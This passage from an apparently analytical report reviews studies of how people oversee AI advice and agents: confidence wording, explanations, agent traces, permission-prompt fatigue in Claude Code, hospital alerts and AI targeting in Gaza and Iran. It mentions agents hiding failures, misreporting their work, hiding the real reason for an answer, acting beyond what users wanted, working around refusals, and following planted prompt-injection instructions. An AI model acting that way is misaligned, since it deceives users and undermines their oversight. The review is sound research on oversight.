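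This approach keeps assessments readable, but the combined rating has the same weaknesses as any single figure. It describes how well the model usually performs, and the question at hand may be unlike the ones the model usually handles. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that models can fail on unfamiliar data, and that errors can build up when one model uses another's output. Suppose four models work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The final answer is then right only about 81% of the time. The technical details could reveal this, but an official who sees a high rating has little reason to ask for them.

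### The West Point experiment

Approvers may also judge an advisor by what they hear about its testing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public responded to descriptions of such testing. The members of the public came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

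Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They saw each aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds, with some of these features partly or fully hidden. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds. In most of these, they answered, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the advisor either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing".

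Cadets switched their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give 14% and 23%, but the ratio between the groups is similar.) The descriptions of the advisor affected only the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advisor was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

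Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a well-tested advisor would be sensible outside the experiment, but the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "well-tested" advisor was no more likely to be right. The cadets had no way to check the claim about reliability, and an approver who reads a vendor's description of its tests is in the same position.

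The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These percentages look low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. In the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for differences such as age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

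The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret. The 516 rounds are about as many as the cadets would have had with AI advice in total, so they probably include those in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to reject.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They were more skilled at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the public's 52%, which is close to guessing, but the difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may have helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Timing may also have mattered, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. The researchers argue that the aircraft task doesn't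 depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI had changed little. But the cadets may have learned to distrust AI by using it, and a public sample from 2025 might have been more cautious too.

### Certainty in fluent prose

A language model usually gives its answer in prose, without a confidence score, and it can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Fregosi and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to take confidence as a sign of accuracy when they lack better information. An approver may therefore assume that an assured, well-written draft has a sound basis, even when the model made up part of it, as an agent did with a Xarelto dose in Guo and colleagues' tests.

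An assured tone is useful evidence only if the model sounds less assured when it is wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts are wrong, and that the model sounds assured in 95% of right drafts and 90% of wrong ones. About 19% of the assured drafts are then wrong, compared with 20% of all drafts, so the approver learns almost nothing from the tone. Now suppose that a second model, with the same error rate, expresses doubt in 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. Only 10% of its assured drafts are wrong, compared with 60% of its doubtful ones. An approver who accepts at most a one-in-six chance of error could sign the assured drafts from the second model but not those from the first.

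Models' expressions of doubt can change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. They changed with paraphrasing in Belem and colleagues' study, and with whether the question was worded in terms of gains or losses in Zhang and colleagues'. An approver who sees "uncertain" may think the evidence is mixed, even though a different phrasing of the same question would have produced a firm answer.

Readers also disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, as Belem and colleagues' raters did. A model could therefore choose its words consistently and still give two approvers different impressions of the risk, as happened with "serious possibility" in 1951.

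Developers can get models to disclose more problems by asking them to, although the agents in Guo and colleagues' tests still hid some failures after such instructions. Asking models to express more doubt can also make them express too much. A model that ends every draft with "please verify this information" doesn't help the approver decide which drafts to verify. People may also reject right answers if the model expresses too much doubt about them, as Fregosi and colleagues' participants did when the AI's confidence was low.

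A percentage that a model writes in its answer, such as "I am 95% sure", needs the same testing as any other confidence score. Developers can collect several hundred drafts that contain the phrase and count how many are right. They can test probability words the same way. If drafts containing "likely" are right 90% of the time and those containing "almost certainly" are right 75% of the time, the wording will mislead approvers even if they all agree on what the words mean.

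Doubts are most useful when they are specific. If an AI writes in a draft order that 60 mg is "probably appropriate", the doctor has to guess how likely an error is and where it might be. If the AI writes that the last kidney test was eight months ago and that the patient has since started a diuretic, the doctor knows what to check, however they interpret "probably".

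## Explanations, action logs and passed checks that reassure

A note that the kidney test is eight months old gives the doctor something to check. Many developers and regulators hope that an AI advisor's reasons will do the same, so that when a recommendation is wrong, its reason will look wrong too and an approver who reads it will catch the error. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a medical model's logic open to review, partly for this purpose.

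This can fail because a process that looks sensible can still produce a wrong result, such as when an agent follows a good plan but misreads one web page. Approvers may also read an explanation instead of checking the facts. A doctor might agree with the rule behind the 60 mg dose and never look at the date of the kidney test.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in which 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone, three with a reasonably accurate AI model and three with a deliberately biased model. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray on which the model had based its prediction.

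Clinicians working alone were 73% accurate. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. That 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps therefore didn't eliminate the harm from the biased models, though they may have reduced it.

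University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the heatmaps revealed the model's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output, not why. To spot the error, a clinician had to work out that the model was treating low bone density as a sign of old age, and old age as a sign of pneumonia.

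Heatmaps have added little in other specialties too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues offered a reason for such disappointing results. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering questions about a passage might have to read an explanation as demanding as the passage itself, so they might skip both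 and accept the AI's answer.

In a test of this, participants saw mazes with four exits and had to choose the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the suggested route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, because following them through the maze was hard work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

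The mazes made checking easy and unusually effective. The route always revealed the error, and everything a participant needed was on the screen.

More recent experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

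On logic questions from the US law school admission test, explanations did help. Eighty people answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was wrong on four. People who saw its explanations accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5%. One likely reason is that a written argument is easier to check against a short written question than a description of shapes is to check against a picture. Even with explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one may be a copying mistake.

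Sometimes approvers can't check an AI's answer at all. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) simulated this by giving 125 high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether the answers were correct.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
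|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is weak. People who saw the model's full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4%) as those who saw the arguments, and each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

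More worryingly, when participants rated the model's reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they rated the reasoning as unhelpful. They were apparently more suspicious of an answer when its reasoning was clumsy than when it was convincing.

Wrong answers may be harder to catch when they come from better models. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers could use a model's justifications to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They gave right and wrong answers equal weight, so a reader who accepted everything would not score well. Across seven models, readers tended to score lower on the more accurate ones, mainly because they had more trouble recognizing those models' wrong answers. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding outside information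 did, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

Language models did most of the reading in that study. In a smaller test with 19 students, justifications lowered accuracy only slightly, from 83.6% to 80.9%. The students could already judge most of the answers without help.

### Long traces from a web-browsing agent

A software agent often explains its work with a trace, which lists its plan and actions beside screenshots. The agent writes the descriptions and the surrounding software takes the screenshots, so a trace is part self-report and part action log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

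In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of 12 completed attempts. In six, it couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only three of the six users noticed. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

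Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The researchers tested each summary on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

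Several participants said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process had seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it can show that the agent visited the right pages in the right order without showing that it misread one of them. But people with the checklist took longer and sometimes felt lost without seeing the process.

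For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged some outputs with the original display and some with the new one. The effect sizes below measure the difference between the displays relative to the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

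| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With so few people, the intervals are very wide, and only the one for confidence excludes zero, by a small margin. These results are better treated as a warning than as a measurement. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong outputs with each display, and that accuracy rose slightly only because they refused two fewer correct outputs.

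The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported as complete, even when the report was wrong. The researchers suspect that the ticks made people more confident. Participants often checked things that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Code that passes its checks

Programmers get similar reassurance when code passes its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this in their experiment on perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a flaw that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it had a silent flaw, which the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

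Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent flaws (39%). For 34 of the 43 flaws they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a flaw as when they fixed one. Their ratings of their own thoroughness differed somewhat more, averaging 3.49 for missed flaws and 4.14 for fixed ones.

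Few participants simply trusted the supplied checks. The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 attempts:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognized the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more flaws in other ways. More attempts failed at an early stage than at any later one, because many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. It still worked on the supplied example and on a test with cancelled charges. A participant could expose the flaw by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total wasn't zero. In five attempts, participants produced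 this kind of evidence but didn't realize what it meant.

Extra checks are therefore a poor sign of good oversight. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent flaws they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they interpreted the results better and seemed to choose more relevant tests. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

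A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts were by six people.

The overall miss rate depends heavily on which flaws the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of them in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account.

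### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also misreport why the model gave its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models followed a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its visible answer. The share ranged from 20% to 95% between models. These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models what was missing from an option they had rejected. About 32% of their specific complaints were about facts that the text did contain. When a fact was missing, adding it changed the models' choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but only in one of three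 sets of tests. Stated reasons still carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations helped other models predict the behaviour of the models that gave them, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

An accurate account of the model's reasoning is not enough for an approver to judge a recommendation, and it is not always necessary. If a model tells a doctor "60 mg because clearance exceeds 50", that may be why it chose the dose, but the dose may still be wrong. A reason that the model made up afterwards can be useful if it leads the doctor to the right laboratory result. Accuracy matters more when the real reason is itself the danger. If an agent sends a file because of instructions planted in a vendor's note, but says that the auditor needs the file, the user has no reason to suspect an attack.

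### When an explanation informs the approver

The value of a check depends on what it can find as well as what it costs. Take the earlier example in which signing a right order gains 1 and signing a wrong one loses 5. Let e be the chance that the order is wrong, d the chance that the check exposes the error if there is one, and k the cost of the check. If the doctor would otherwise sign, and the check never leads them to refuse a right order, it is worth:

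5 × e × d − k

Suppose 10% of orders are wrong. Working out the dose from scratch might expose 95% of the errors but take effort valued at 0.30, leaving a net value of about 0.18. Opening the laboratory page might expose 90% and take effort valued at 0.05, leaving a net value of 0.40. Reading the advisor's reason might take effort valued at only 0.02, but if it exposes 5% of the errors, its net value is almost zero. Reading the reason does harm if it makes the doctor confident enough not to open the laboratory page.

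An explanation therefore informs approvers when it lets them check the claim that matters with less effort than redoing the work. The highlighted routes did this in large mazes, and a cited source can do it for a factual claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

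Making one claim easy to check doesn't help if the error is in another. The agent that compared aquarium passes could have shown all its arithmetic correctly, and a user who checked every sum would still have accepted the wrong saving. If the agent had said that it couldn't find the child's price and had used an estimate, the user would have known which number to look up.

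## Repeated requests, heavy workloads and little time

An approver can check a doubtful number only if they read the request containing it. People who answer dozens of similar requests a day tend to read each one less closely, a decline known as approval fatigue. This fatigue can happen even when every request is accurate and clearly worded.

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission before it runs a command. The developer reads the first request, finds it harmless and approves it. The next 50 go the same way. Approving a request lets the work continue, while reading it carefully takes time and never turns up a problem, so the developer starts approving requests as soon as they appear. If the agent then asks to delete a folder that has no backup, the developer approves the request without reading it, even if the prompt names the folder correctly.

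Skimming is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that approving a dangerous one causes a loss of 5, and that reading a request carefully takes effort valued at 0.02 and always reveals the danger. Careful reading then prevents an average loss of 0.005 per request, a quarter of the value of the effort. But if the agent can reach a company's customer database and a dangerous command would cause a loss of 5,000, the same reading prevents an average loss of 5 per request and is well worth the effort. A developer can form the habit of skimming in a test environment, where little can go wrong, and keep it when the agent has access to something valuable.

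### An experiment with planted commands

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the agent, thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The gap between the two figures shows that people don't approve everything the agent shows them, but not how much of the difference is due to attention. Users see a plan before the work starts, described in ordinary language, and may reject it just to ask for a change. A permission prompt usually concerns one routine command, so there is less to object to. The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them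 off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

To find out how often people miss a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

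The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). A classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The published totals also show how far the two kinds of review overlapped:

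| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. If people like these testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, they would have added very little protection, because they tended to miss the same commands.

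The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. However, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The overall catch rate is therefore only a rough guide to what happens in real work, even though the sample was large.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If it wasn't, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to see the command late, and their carelessness would look like fatigue.

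Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused. Without that number, the 13.6% catch rate doesn't show whether testers recognized any of the dangerous requests, because refusing 13.6% of all requests at random would produce the same rate. The testers probably did better than chance, since Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of prompts overall, but those users are a different group doing different work.

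The company published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. It reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The experiment compared the classifier with these testers, who clicked through prompts, so it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would have done.

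Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But another AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

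### How many dangerous requests get through

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users have.

At that assumed rate, 20,000 prompts would include 20 dangerous ones. The catch rates from the experiment then give these results:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests approved |
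|---|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| Classifier | 89% | 17.8 | 2.2 |

A manager who watched only the approval rate would not notice the difference between a fresh reviewer and a tired one. A drop from 17% to 5% means approving between two and three more requests out of 20,000, which raises the approval rate by about 0.01 percentage points. The refusals are just as uninformative, because a user who refuses 3% of 20,000 prompts refuses 600, and at least 580 of those must be harmless.

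The calculation also suggests why reviewers get so little practice. Anthropic estimates that the prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At 100 a day, a developer would take 200 working days to review 20,000 prompts and would see a dangerous one about once every two weeks. A developer who approved it might not learn of the mistake for some time, or ever.

This matters more when a larger share of requests is dangerous, and that share varies with the agent and what it can access. If only one request in 100,000 were dangerous, 20,000 requests would have about a one-in-five chance of including a dangerous one, and even approvers who often missed dangerous requests would rarely allow harm.

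### Why developers approve without reading

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

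People probably overestimate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher.

The interviews suggest that habit is one cause. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar, and said there was no way to go through them all. Another practitioner pointed out that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

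Deadlines have a similar effect, even on people who are not tired of the prompts. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and deciding to test whether the agent's output ran without reading any of it. A better-worded prompt would not have helped, because the practitioner had already decided not to read anything the agent produced.

In the survey, 77% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the danger is visible. The request to send report.csv to the auditor would not have stood out, because the user expected the agent to send the auditor a file.

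Some practitioners are also unsure what a refusal achieves. One refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Developers build agents to try another approach when one is blocked, which is often useful. If a user refuses to let an agent open a password file because the file is private, the agent may reasonably continue without opening it. But if the user meant that the agent should not use the password at all, finding it somewhere else would defeat the purpose of the refusal. People who doubt that refusing makes a difference have less reason to read the requests.

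Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would gradually stop asking about the actions that the user had been approving without reading.

Developers also review an agent's work selectively after it has finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. Most of the developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards, many spot-checked its output and its summary of the changes instead of reading everything. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and some took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

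Developers take shortcuts partly because reviewing an agent's code is repetitive. When a developer finds a mistake and asks the agent to fix it, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. One developer said that checking every step was impossible if they wanted to move fast. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

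The shortcuts still fail in predictable ways. Agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study often abandoned steps they had planned, so an approved plan is a poor record of the work they did. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did not fix most of the silent flaws in code that had passed the supplied checks.

One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when most participants gave agents small tasks. Agents now do much longer tasks, which leaves more to review at the end.

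In both studies, volunteers described their own behaviour, so the results are better evidence of why people skip checks than of how often they do. But the reasons the volunteers gave fit the low catch rate in the testers' experiment, where the danger was plain from the text of the prompt.

### Overridden warnings in hospitals

Doctors face a similar stream of interruptions from prescribing software, which warns them about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses. They can usually override a warning. Overriding an interaction warning, for example, may be reasonable if the patient has taken the two drugs together safely for years, or if the doctor has already arranged a blood test to watch for the problem.

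An override rate, like an approval rate, therefore doesn't show whether people are choosing well. Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 warnings, of which 50 should change the order, and doctors override 900. If the 100 warnings they act on include all 50 important ones, the doctors are choosing well. If they pick 100 at random, they override about 45 of the 50. The override rate is 90% in both cases. The hospital can tell them apart only by checking a sample of the overridden warnings against the patients' records.

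Removing unimportant warnings should make the rest more informative. If the hospital in this example removed 600 unimportant warnings, the share of warnings that mattered would rise from 5% to 12.5%. But doctors would benefit only if they read the remaining warnings more closely, and the hospital might also remove some important ones.

Medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed dangerous orders more often when the software failed to warn them than when they had no warning system. Doctors who have come to rely on the software may assume that an order is safe if no warning appears, so a hospital that turns off a warning has to tell them what the software no longer checks.

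### Reviewing AI-generated targets in Gaza

In military targeting, an AI system can produce proposals faster than people can investigate them. The Israeli army has confirmed that it used AI tools to help identify targets during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. One tool, the Gospel, suggests buildings and other structures, and another, Lavender, scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. A former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel generated 100 a day, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald.

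It is much less certain how closely people reviewed the targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that one intelligence source had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). Abraham's sources also said that the list had included as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

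If those figures were right and the accuracy held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would have identified almost none of them, because the check could not distinguish a militant from another man with a similar pattern of phone calls and contacts. Spending longer on the same check would not have helped.

The army denied that its review was a formality. According to The Conversation, it said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. In June 2024, it described the Gospel and Lavender as tools that only help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that most public information about the systems comes from +972 and its partner, Local Call.

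Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, the software analyses the data first, and they differ on what the analysts did next. The army's statement describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what some people did, so both could be true.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people familiar with the work said that, at the start of the war, the Israeli army had begun requiring only one piece of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, instead of two. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without confirming the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The army replied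 that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that its tools had made targeting more accurate.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's reporting to conclude that the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. The reporting contradicts the claim that 20 seconds was the norm, but it also includes accounts of people skipping the checks, so it doesn't show that review was generally thorough. Some of the Post's anonymous sources may also have spoken to +972, so the similar details in the two reports may not be independent confirmation.

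In the same investigation, former officials said that intelligence reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. Commanders who didn't know which findings came from the algorithm could not have given those findings extra scrutiny, even with more time.

### Faster targeting in the war with Iran

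The US military used its Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day. Kahn and colleagues write that the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders within minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took.

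The pace of strikes alone doesn't show whether the reviews were hurried. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and staff may have prepared some of the targets before the war. If each target had taken one reviewer 30 minutes, about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift could have reviewed them all in a day.

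Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to CFR, but his statement doesn't establish how long they had or what they knew. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (March 2026) described the exact use of Maven as unclear. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that makes the software, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how it had performed.

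Outside experts are more worried. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies AI in war, calling the time that operators have to review targets "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. These are informed judgements rather than measurements of how long reviews took.

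Time pressure can also lead people to reject correct information. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode this with their own wrong judgement.

On the first day of the 2026 war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the total at more than 170. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is unknown whether a hurried approval contributed.

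If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer could have confirmed that the target matched the file without learning that the file was wrong. Similarly, a doctor could confirm that 60 mg is the right dose based on a kidney test from eight months ago. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

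## What an approval screen should show

A hurried approver rarely looks for more information, so most of what they know about a request comes from the screen. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, nearly all from research papers, and tried out five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to interrupt the user with frequent requests or to let an AI reviewer decide, with little that the user could see or change.

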